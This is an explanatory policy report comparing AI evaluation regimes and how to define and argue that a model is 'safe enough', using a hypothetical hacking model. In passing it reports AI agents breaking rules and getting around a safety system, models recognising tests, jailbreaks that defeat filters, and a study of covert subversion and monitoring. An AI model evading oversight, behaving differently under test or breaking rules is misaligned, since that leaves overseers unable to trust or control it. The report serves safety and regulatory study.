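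There are also lighter tests during development, at points the developer chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or when more staff get access. Such a test might have detected the behaviour that OpenAI's agents first showed in May, two months before the attack, provided the company counted the model as covered by the code.

The developer decides what "acceptable" means. For each of the four main risks, it must define measurable tiers based at least partly on capability, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Suppose Larch's developer sets a tier at 50 percent success on the practice networks and promises a strong filter for any model above it. A rival with an identical model makes the same promise but sets its tier at 90 percent. Both models score 80 percent, but only Larch's developer has to add the filter. Both could say they had followed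 the procedure, although the AI Office could challenge the rival's reasons for choosing 90.

The code partly limits this freedom by requiring developers to justify their tiers and add a safety margin for errors, such as testers failing to bring out a model's full ability or attackers getting round the safeguards. CSET sees a further advantage in fixing the criteria beforehand, because a company cannot then loosen them when a release is near, but it still worries that commercial interests will affect how much risk companies accept.

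Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must write a report for the AI Office that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. This is far more than American officials are entitled to see under the executive order. But the signatory can release the model without waiting for the office to agree with the report.

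The public gets much less information. According to CSET, developers have to publish summaries only when a model may pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Independent researchers may tell the public more. Under the code, signatories give some outside evaluators free access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The developer normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

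### The European Commission's own evaluations

The Commission has also been able to test models itself since 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, and detailed rules for doing so came into force eight days later. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes. The first is to find out whether its developer has complied with the Act, if documents and other information are not enough to settle that. The second is to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Neither purpose involves testing every new model before release.

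Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), whoever requests access must state the purpose and reasons, and the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. It may include the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the computers that run it and anything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing.

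These rules make it useful for officials to have a clear objective. An official who wanted to know whether Larch's filter worked would ask for the finished product, while one investigating the model's hacking ability could explain why the filter had to be removed. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended an explicit right to test models both with and without safeguards. The final article on access does not mention safeguards, but access equal to that of the developer's staff would probably include versions without them.

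Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

In an emergency, the Commission may keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that someone has broken the Act. Officials must therefore consider the developer's conduct as well as the model's danger. If Larch proved dangerous even though its developer had assessed it honestly and followed every procedure, the Commission would have to argue that leaving the danger in place was itself a breach of Article 55, or else use its slower powers.

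The Commission's findings will not necessarily become public. Uuk criticised the March draft for having no provision to publish the outcome of an evaluation, and recommended publishing summaries with trade secrets removed. The final rules on access, experts and confidentiality give the public no right to see results, although a developer facing a possible fine has the right to see documents from its file. The draft also set no minimum length for an evaluation, and the final text leaves the time limit for access to be set in each individual decision. The final rules go further than the draft on the independence of experts, and require them to declare their interests.

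### The British institute

UK AISI set out its approach to evaluations in February 2024. It wrote that the evaluations were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety and that it did not aim to designate any system as safe.

Ministers have described the work in broader terms. In October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to find risks early, check safeguards and "help keep people safe", The Indian Express reported. The institute can identify risks and test safeguards, but it has much less control over whether people are kept safe, because it cannot stop a release.

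The institute's safeguard testing bears more directly on the deployment question than the American benchmark does. If its staff find a universal jailbreak and the developer fixes it before release, customers get a safer product without legal compulsion. But fixing known weaknesses doesn't show how many others remain, and the institute has no legal standard for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

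The programme also depends on decisions made abroad. In a letter published in September, the institute said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Narayan said he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models, but he did not name all those it was evaluating. A developer's agreement with the institute therefore does not guarantee that the institute has tested a particular model.

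### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and has a more limited aim, which is transparency. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

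*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the thinking behind SB 53. Because AI changes so quickly, legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is meant to reduce this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It relies on companies to design their own methods of managing risk and to disclose the evidence for them, and it gives government bodies ways to verify what the companies say.

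Compliance with the law therefore depends mainly on a company's claims and process. The law sets no minimum test and no score that would stop a release. A company could comply by choosing an easy hacking test, describing it accurately in its framework, running it on schedule and reporting a reassuring result, even if the test missed most of what the model could do. But outside experts could read the framework and point out that the test was weak, which they could not do with a classified benchmark. Ziosi and her co-authors regard the law as a first step and think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. They note that the state still has to settle practical matters such as how detailed the frameworks should be.

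SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks elsewhere, according to Ziosi. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois took up the same approach in SB 315. Laws of this kind give the state information about how developers manage risk, but officials do not decide whether each model is safe.

Two other Californian bills concern who checks developers' claims. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, began in 2025 as a proposal for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, to which the public could report misconduct. SB 813, as introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney the same year, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify developers. Certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its models.

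These proposals could affect how far people trust an evaluation's result, but they do not determine what the evaluation tests for. Under SB 813 as McNerney introduced it, the standard a certifier applied would have mattered a great deal, because a developer could later rely on the certificate in court.

### The American AI Security Act

Of the bills before Congress, the American AI Security Act comes closest to a government check that models must pass before release. Its sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said the aim was to ensure "that we can safely deploy AI" (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, 2026). He announced the bill in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It is now before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

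Developers would have to give the NSA access to a powerful model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. Developers could generally deploy the model only if they carried out the agency's recommendations, but MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that they could also go ahead if the government did not finish the review in time.

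Gottheimer promises safe deployment, but the review mainly examines dangerous capability. The NSA would quickly establish that Larch could carry out cyberattacks. It would be harder to decide which safeguards made that ability tolerable in a public product. Reviewers could look into this because they would have the developer's safety tests and deployment plans, but unless the law or the regulations under it set a standard for acceptable risk, they would have to decide case by case how strong a safeguard to recommend.

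The deadline would create another ambiguity. A company's announcement that its model had "completed the NSA process" might mean that the NSA had examined the model and the company had made every change the agency requested, or that 60 days had passed and the agency had not finished. Customers could not tell which unless the company or the NSA told them.

The review, like any test tied to release, would not cover a model that the company kept internal. It also would not specifically examine whether an agent tends to break rules while carrying out an ordinary task.

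S. 2938, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate, would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and ban developers from deploying an advanced system unless they comply with their duties under the programme, which include supplying information about the system. It would fine violators at least $1 million a day. As written, the ban depends on whether the developer has met these duties, not on whether the system has passed a test or the department has found it safe.

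### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would focus on the developer. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan based it on part of a larger draft that they published in June. Under that draft, large developers would publish frameworks covering catastrophic risks, security and safeguards, and independent verification organisations supervised by the Commerce Department would audit them (ABA Banking Journal, *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Trahan's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the defined terms. Such a definition could give auditors a standard for judging whether a company's protections are sufficient, as well as whether the company has done what it promised.

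According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because this covers development and internal use, the secretary could act on a model that no customer had ever used, which neither the executive order nor the NSA review provides for.

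This emergency power is separate from the bill's yearly audits, which would be a poor way to discover an imminent danger. The secretary would more likely rely on the incident reports that the bill requires, or on warnings from the company or its staff, and might have to decide before anyone had run a suitable test. Congress could link the audits to the emergency power by specifying which findings an auditor must report to the secretary immediately.

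Trahan is now rewriting the bill. The version she and Obernolte introduced would prevent states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, but on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would keep state laws with stronger protections, according to Broadband Breakfast. The new version would also require disclosures and audits concerning AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico. By 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

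Neither this bill nor Gottheimer's has become law, and both will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can still veto legislation. Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on advanced models but considers the timing and scope of any law uncertain.

### China's content assessment

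China requires approval before release, though mostly for a different purpose. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the government. Loesel (2026) writes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that officials came to withhold approval until they were satisfied with both a model's safety and its agreement with what the government calls "core socialist values". The assessment therefore determines whether a model can be deployed, but a model can fail because of its political content even if it could not help anyone build a weapon.

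Loesel opposes government review in the United States and presents China as a warning. He argues that the Chinese system began as a light registration requirement and gradually became licensing. His account is relevant even to someone who favours approval regulation, because "security" can refer to cyberattacks, social stability or criticism of the government, and a regulator that can block a product has great power to decide which of these the word covers.

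### The regimes compared

China's is the only regime below in which officials already routinely decide, before release, whether the public may use a model. In the Western programmes now in force, the developer normally makes that decision, even where officials have emergency powers or can intervene later. The entries for bills describe what each bill would do if Congress passed it in its present form.

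| Regime and status | Stated purpose | Question the test answers | What the result triggers | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US Executive Order 14409**, in force since June 2026 | Promote AI innovation and security | Capability and preparedness: how good is the model at hacking, and what should defenders repair? | Designation as a covered model; voluntary early access for government and trusted partners | Agencies; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
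| **CAISI agreements**, voluntary | Share information, encourage improvements and keep government informed | Mainly capability, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons | Possible changes by the developer; no legal duty to act | Government and the developer; no provision for public transparency in the first agreements |
| **EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice**, in force since August 2025; code voluntary | Protect health, safety and rights while supporting the European market | Deployment and operation, against risk levels that the developer sets | The developer proceeds, or adds protections and reassesses | The AI Office; the public gets limited summaries |
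| **EU AI Act, Article 92**, in force since August 2026 | Check compliance or investigate systemic risk | Process, or the model's risks, depending on the purpose stated | Requests for protections, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines | The Commission and its experts; the developer, if it faces a fine |
| **UK AISI**, voluntary | Identify risks, test safeguards and help keep people safe | Capability, and how well safeguards resist attack | Advice and repairs; no power to stop a release | Government and the developer; the public sees what either publishes |
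| **California SB 53**, in force; similar frameworks in New York (from January 2027) and Illinois | Make developers' risk management transparent and gather evidence for future policy | Claims and process | Publication and incident reports; penalties for breaking the rules | The public sees frameworks and summaries; the state also receives reports on incidents and internal use |
| **American AI Security Act**, in House committees | Let the country "safely deploy AI" | Capability: could the model help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons? | Recommendations that the developer must generally follow; release also allowed if the review is late | The NSA; the developer receives its recommendations |
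| **FRONTIER Act**, introduced; Trahan is rewriting it | Reduce catastrophic risk through audits and transparency | Process, and for the largest developers whether the framework is adequate | Audit findings; a separate emergency power to suspend or restrict a model | Auditors and the Commerce Department; the public sees transparency reports |
| **China's security assessment**, in force since 2023 | Security of public AI services | Deployment, including whether the model's content is politically acceptable | Registration, or no public release | The regulator and the developer |

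## Defining "safe enough" before the test begins

The European code leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, but few have defined how much they tolerate in terms that outsiders can verify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' published safety policies, and every company scored below 25 percent on this criterion. The US government has had similar trouble. In June 2026, after the government revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, a former White House staff member complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what standard a model had to meet for a broad release.

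*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. No test can establish that until someone has chosen which harms count, what exactly the evaluators are judging, who will use it and for how long, what to compare it with, and how much risk is too much. These choices have to come before the test, or a company could fit them to its results.

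### Five choices behind the word "safe"

Larch, the hypothetical model that is unusually good at hacking, might help someone attack a hospital, but it might also give a patient bad medical advice or treat job applicants unfairly. Tests of its hacking ability provide no evidence about the other two harms, so a claim based on those tests should cover only hacking. Tests of ability are poorly suited to finding some harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives risks to fundamental rights as an example.

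The developer also has to specify what it is judging, which could be the bare model, the chat product with its filter, or the product in one setting, such as a hospital's IT department. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, results from the filtered product are almost irrelevant, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

Users and time limits matter for a similar reason. A filter that stops casual users may not stop a criminal gang, and one that works in January may fail in June after someone posts a new jailbreak online. If a claim covers 12 months, the developer has a date by which to test again.

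A *baseline* is what evaluators compare the model with. Evaluators can set an absolute limit on total risk without using a baseline, measure *marginal risk* (the risk a model adds to what existing models and tools already make possible), or weigh the model's risks against its benefits. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and the harms are hard to quantify. It can also obscure who gains and who loses. For example, software companies might get most of Larch's benefits while hospital patients bear most of the risk.

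The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) separates thresholds for dangerous ability from thresholds for acceptable training or deployment. Larch's score is above its developer's threshold for dangerous ability, so the developer knows Larch needs safeguards. To decide whether Larch is safe enough with those safeguards, the developer needs a limit on harm.

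According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which leave out factors such as the number of attackers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting systems by expected harm instead, and deciding in advance how the company will respond to each tier.

### Risk as probability times severity

Expected harm depends on how likely each bad outcome is and how bad it would be. *CENTRY* (2026), which builds on NIST's definition of risk, measures it over a stated period. The calculation multiplies the probability of each outcome (p) by its severity (s) and adds up the results:

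risk = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + (p₃ × s₃) + …

Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of causing an attack that costs $50 million in the coming year, and a 0.01 percent chance of causing one that costs $10 billion. Each possibility adds $1 million to the expected harm, for a total of $2 million. If the chance of the larger attack is instead 0.1 percent, the total is $11 million. Evaluators could not determine from a few weeks of testing which of these figures is right.

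Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but a new model has no such record. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) add in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence for estimating their probability. Attackers also change their methods, and users may discover abilities that the evaluators missed.

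*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests starting with how often a harm occurs without AI, which analysts can estimate from historical rates, past incidents and expert judgment. They then estimate how much AI adds. The method is harder to apply to a system that escapes human control, because there is no record of that harm without AI. Even where the method works, its numbers are rough, but once analysts write them down, critics can point to the ones they think are wrong.

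### Rewriting "Larch is safe to deploy"

Larch's developer could replace the claim that "Larch is safe to deploy" with this one:

> In the 12 months after release, the public chat product running Larch, with its filter and account monitoring on, will cause at most five break-ins at American hospitals by people without hacking skills beyond those that would happen if Larch stayed unreleased and the AI models already on sale remained available.

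To support this claim, the developer needs to estimate how many break-ins Larch would add. Suppose analysts expect 1,500 unskilled people to try to use Larch against a hospital, and account monitoring shuts each one out after 50 attempts. Testers got useful help from the product in 2 of 1,000 requests, or 0.2 percent (a figure with its own statistical error). If every attempt has an independent 0.2 percent chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of getting help at least once, since 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.095. About 150 people would therefore get help. If 2 percent of them then managed a break-in they couldn't have managed otherwise, Larch would add three break-ins, which is within the limit.

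Evidence could now refute the claim. If monitoring closed an account only after 100 attempts, about 18 percent of the attackers would get help, and the estimate would rise to 5.4 break-ins. Testing therefore has to cover the monitoring as well as the filter. The estimate also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful because attackers share what they learn. If one attacker posted a reliable jailbreak online, all 1,500 might get help, and the estimate would rise to 30 break-ins.

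The verdict also depends on the baseline. Suppose hospitals would suffer 20 such break-ins a year without modern AI, and now suffer 50 because of the models already on sale. Most would-be attackers are content with those models, so only 1,500 are expected to try Larch. If Larch were the only such model, 12,500 people would try it and add about 25 break-ins.

| Baseline | Break-ins without Larch | Break-ins with Larch | Added by Larch | Verdict, with a limit of five |
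|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models already on sale | 50 | 53 | 3 | Safe enough |
| No modern AI | 20 | 45 | 25 | Not safe enough |

Larch, its filter and the test results are the same in both rows. No model could pass an absolute limit of 40 break-ins a year, because the country already exceeds it. Even so, keeping Larch off the market would prevent only three break-ins. If Larch also helped hospitals repair weaknesses that would otherwise have led to ten break-ins, a comparison of risks and benefits would favour releasing it.

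For harms that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favors marginal risk, as long as evaluators report the increase as an amount and not a percentage. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

### When each release becomes the next baseline

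Larch's release takes the total from 50 break-ins to 53. The next company compares its model with a market that now includes Larch, and the model passes because it adds only another three. After ten such releases, hospitals suffer 80 break-ins a year, although no company has exceeded its limit. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn that each model may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. If the baseline had stayed at 50, the second model would have failed, because it took the total to 56.

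In October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, the safety policies of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a model that had a dangerous ability but lacked comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

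The case for such clauses is that safeguards take time and money, and achieve little if attackers can switch to a rival's model. In its policy, Anthropic described the extra risk in that situation as small, and said it would also press for US regulation to reduce the total risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly argues that a model whose weights anyone can download adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. Comparison can also be the only practical method when nobody knows the true error rate of an AI system or of the process it would replace. Evaluators can still compare the two, as Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose in *MARIA*.

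Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk in general but object to using competitors as the baseline. A company can rarely verify what a rival's model can do or how well its safeguards work. Some harms, such as those from bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe product adds to the damage even if it is no worse than the first. Attackers may also combine models. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting a company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" for developers of open-weight models to compare each release with their previous one.

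The discussion under *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, gives an extreme example of the problem. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 96 percent with two developers and 99.2 percent with all three, so each could truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points.

The defenders are right that blocking Larch would prevent only three break-ins. But if every developer considers only its own addition, nobody is responsible for the total. Fixing the baseline at a past date would limit the total, but it would be unfair to the second company, whose model is no more dangerous than Larch. One developer cannot resolve this alone, because dividing a common limit requires a regulator or an agreement among competitors. Until there is one, developers could at least specify which baseline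 they used, as Alaga and Chen recommend, and report the result against both baselines.

### Safety cases, step by step

Developers can present a claim like the one about Larch in a *safety case*. Safety-critical industries used these structured arguments long before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Larch's developer might build one like this:

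1. State the main claim, including the harm, product, users, period, baseline and limit.
2. Divide it into smaller claims that would together make it true. For Larch, these would include that the filter fails on no more than 0.2 percent of requests, that monitoring closes an attacker's account within 50 attempts, and that no more than 2 percent of the people who get help can use it to break in.
3. Attach evidence to each smaller claim. Attacks on the product can test the filter and the monitoring, and a trial in which beginners attack practice networks can help estimate the 2 percent.
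4. Explain why the evidence supports the claim, and list what the argument takes for granted.
5. Give the case to someone who did not write it and ask them to find the flaws.
6. Name the events that would make the case invalid, such as the publication of a universal jailbreak, and reopen it if one occurs.

Dividing the main claim into smaller ones shows outsiders what to check. In November 2026 OpenAI arranged for Apollo Research to spend four months inside the company assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi lists the four claims Apollo will examine: training did not encourage such subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If any of these proved false, readers of Apollo's findings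 would know which part of the argument had failed. Even if all four proved true, OpenAI would still need other evidence that customers could not misuse its products.

### Declare and justify

A safety case can look complete but leave out an assumption that everything else depends on. Barnett and Thiergart therefore want regulators to require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications, and developers would publish the list unless it would help attackers.

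A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators considered every important route to harm, chose a suitable practice task and brought out the model's full ability. If the developer cannot justify all three assumptions, a low score is not reassuring, even if the test was run carefully.

The assumption about practice tasks is especially demanding because it requires that any model that fails the task also be unable to carry out the real attack. A model might fail to fetch a hidden file from a practice network and still get into a hospital's computers by writing a convincing email to a receptionist, so even an accurate low score would not show that the model is safe.

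Developers also use tests to forecast what their next models will be able to do. Barnett and Thiergart list seven further assumptions behind these forecasts. One is that warning signs will appear long enough before a dangerous ability for periodic testing to catch them. They argue that nobody can robustly justify this at present, since no method can predict whether warning signs will come first or how far ahead.

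Barnett and Thiergart would halt the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions held with "very high probability". A developer could fairly object that this comes close to a ban on building more advanced models, because Barnett and Thiergart consider many of the assumptions impossible to justify today. They might accept that consequence, but a regulator who did not could still require developers to declare their assumptions without imposing the automatic halt. If Larch's developer had to disclose that its estimate assumes attackers will not share jailbreaks, a reviewer would know to challenge that assumption.

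### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Most safety cases for AI have concerned deployment. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began to apply the idea to training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), in August 2026 the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks) on hold until it had more evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company describes making this documentation a full safety case as an aspiration.

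The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would track whether models recognise tests, set levels at which this recognition blocks further progress, and store agents' records where nobody can alter them. Bu (卜) describes the review in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn. A colleague outside the training team looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. A training run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert. This might have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert.

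The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to customers.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed something similar two years earlier. The people with a veto under OpenAI's guidelines work for OpenAI, whereas in Belfield's proposal independent assessors would review the case and a regulator might eventually have to approve the run, as regulators do for rocket launches.

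The guidelines also prompted an argument about the threshold. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes Sean Heelan's complaint that OpenAI treats its training as something that must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks a company should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would tolerate some interference if the possible damage were well within OpenAI's ability to pay and the company did pay, but he treats unlimited damage differently. He would welcome the guidelines if OpenAI carried them out in full, though he doubts they would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Two reviewers could agree on every fact in a safety case and still disagree about whether to continue because one applied Heelan's standard and the other thezvi's.

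### The comparison with nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have set numerical thresholds for acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Having two levels avoids a weakness of Larch's single limit, which gives a developer that expects 4.9 additional break-ins no reason to improve. An AI regulator could forbid releases that would add more than 20 break-ins, accept those that would add fewer than one, and require practical improvements for those in between.

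A risk of 1 in a million a year is too small to confirm by observation, so engineers calculate it from how often parts such as pumps and valves fail and how those failures could combine. Larch's developer cannot make the same calculation. People designed each part of a reactor for a purpose, whereas a model picks up abilities in training that its developer did not plan and may not discover. OpenAI cites this "emergent complexity" as a reason it will be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

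Unlike pumps, attackers look for ways around a safety system, and so did OpenAI's agents. The unit of measurement is also a problem. A year of operation at one plant is a fairly stable unit, but a developer may run thousands of copies of a model and replace it within months. A limit of "1 in a million per model per year" would sound exact, but evaluators would have no good way to show that a model met it.

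Other parts of nuclear practice do not depend on such a number. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, wants AI companies to copy the redundancy of nuclear plants and busy airports, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. An inspector can check whether a second barrier exists, and whether it works when the first is switched off, without knowing the probability that both will fail.

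### Whether a model can be safe apart from its use

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) doubt that regulators should judge general-purpose models at all. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help choose whom to hire, and each use has its own dangers. A rule for the whole model has to leave out the details that make a particular use worrying. It must rely instead on technical properties such as the model's size, which are easy to measure but poor guides to harm.

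Testing runs into the same difficulty. Evaluators can check a system that predicts loan defaults against what borrowers did, but a general-purpose model has no single task to check, and its scores on general benchmarks are often only loosely related to how well it does real work. Wang and colleagues want regulators to focus on particular uses and their effects.

They are right about many harms. Nobody can certify that a model is fair to job applicants without knowing how an employer will use it, and an employment regulator is better placed to judge that than a laboratory testing the model in advance. *CENTRY* likewise treats a model's risk as dependent on the conditions of deployment. But this is mainly a reason to specify the use in the claim, as Larch's developer did by naming the public chat product, unskilled attackers and American hospitals.

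Some dangers also arise before anyone has chosen a use for a model. For example, a rule about what customers may do with AI would not have covered OpenAI's internal research model. The relevant context was the company's own research network, including what the agents could reach from it and how quickly staff could stop them. A developer can describe that setting precisely and let an outsider test the description, even if it doesn't know how the model will eventually be used.

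## Choosing tests that answer the question

Larch's developer divided its safety claim into smaller claims that need different kinds of evidence. It has to show that the filter fails on no more than 0.2 percent of requests, and that no more than 2 percent of the people who get help can use it to break into a hospital. Attacking the filter another 1,000 times would give a more reliable estimate of how often it fails, but not of how many people can use the help, because that depends on what beginners do with a useful answer.

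A test has *validity* for a conclusion if its score is a good reason to believe that conclusion. A written driving exam is a valid test of whether someone knows the road signs, but not of whether they can park. A longer exam would measure their knowledge of signs more precisely and still wouldn't test their parking. Whether a test of an AI model is good likewise depends on what someone intends to conclude from it.

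### Matching tests to questions

Evaluators mainly use five kinds of test, and each helps to answer some of the six questions a testing regime might ask.

| Kind of test | What evaluators do | Questions it helps answer | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Give the model tools, time and repeated attempts at a hard task, with filters off | Capability; preparedness | Treating failure as proof that the model lacks the ability |
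| Attack on safeguards | Try to get harmful help from the finished product, and adapt after each refusal | Deployment; claims about safeguards | Assuming that real attackers will fail as often as the testers did |
| Observation of propensities | Give the model realistic work and record what it does unprompted | Operation; deployment | Assuming that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test |
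| Trial with human participants | Give some people the model, chosen at random, and compare their results with other people's | Deployment; preparedness | Treating the result for one group of people as the worst case |
| Audit of documents | Compare records, settings and logs with the rules or with published claims | Process; claims | Treating complete paperwork as evidence of how the model behaves |

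For Larch, testers could attack the product to check the filter, and a trial with beginners could check the 2 percent figure. An auditor could look through account logs to see whether monitoring shuts people out within 50 attempts. None of this would show whether the engineers' unfiltered copy was safe to run.

### What a high score can prove

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far. The test is a practice network that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

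One genuine success is enough to show that a model can break into a given network, however many other attempts fail. But it shows this only for the conditions of the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the test network had automated protection but nobody responding to intrusions, and that it lacked software updates from September onwards. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

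Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that the practice network may be more secure than many real ones. That is a good reason for companies to improve their defences, as he urged, but it is not evidence about the product OpenAI sells. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and AISI has acknowledged that the public does not get them in this form.

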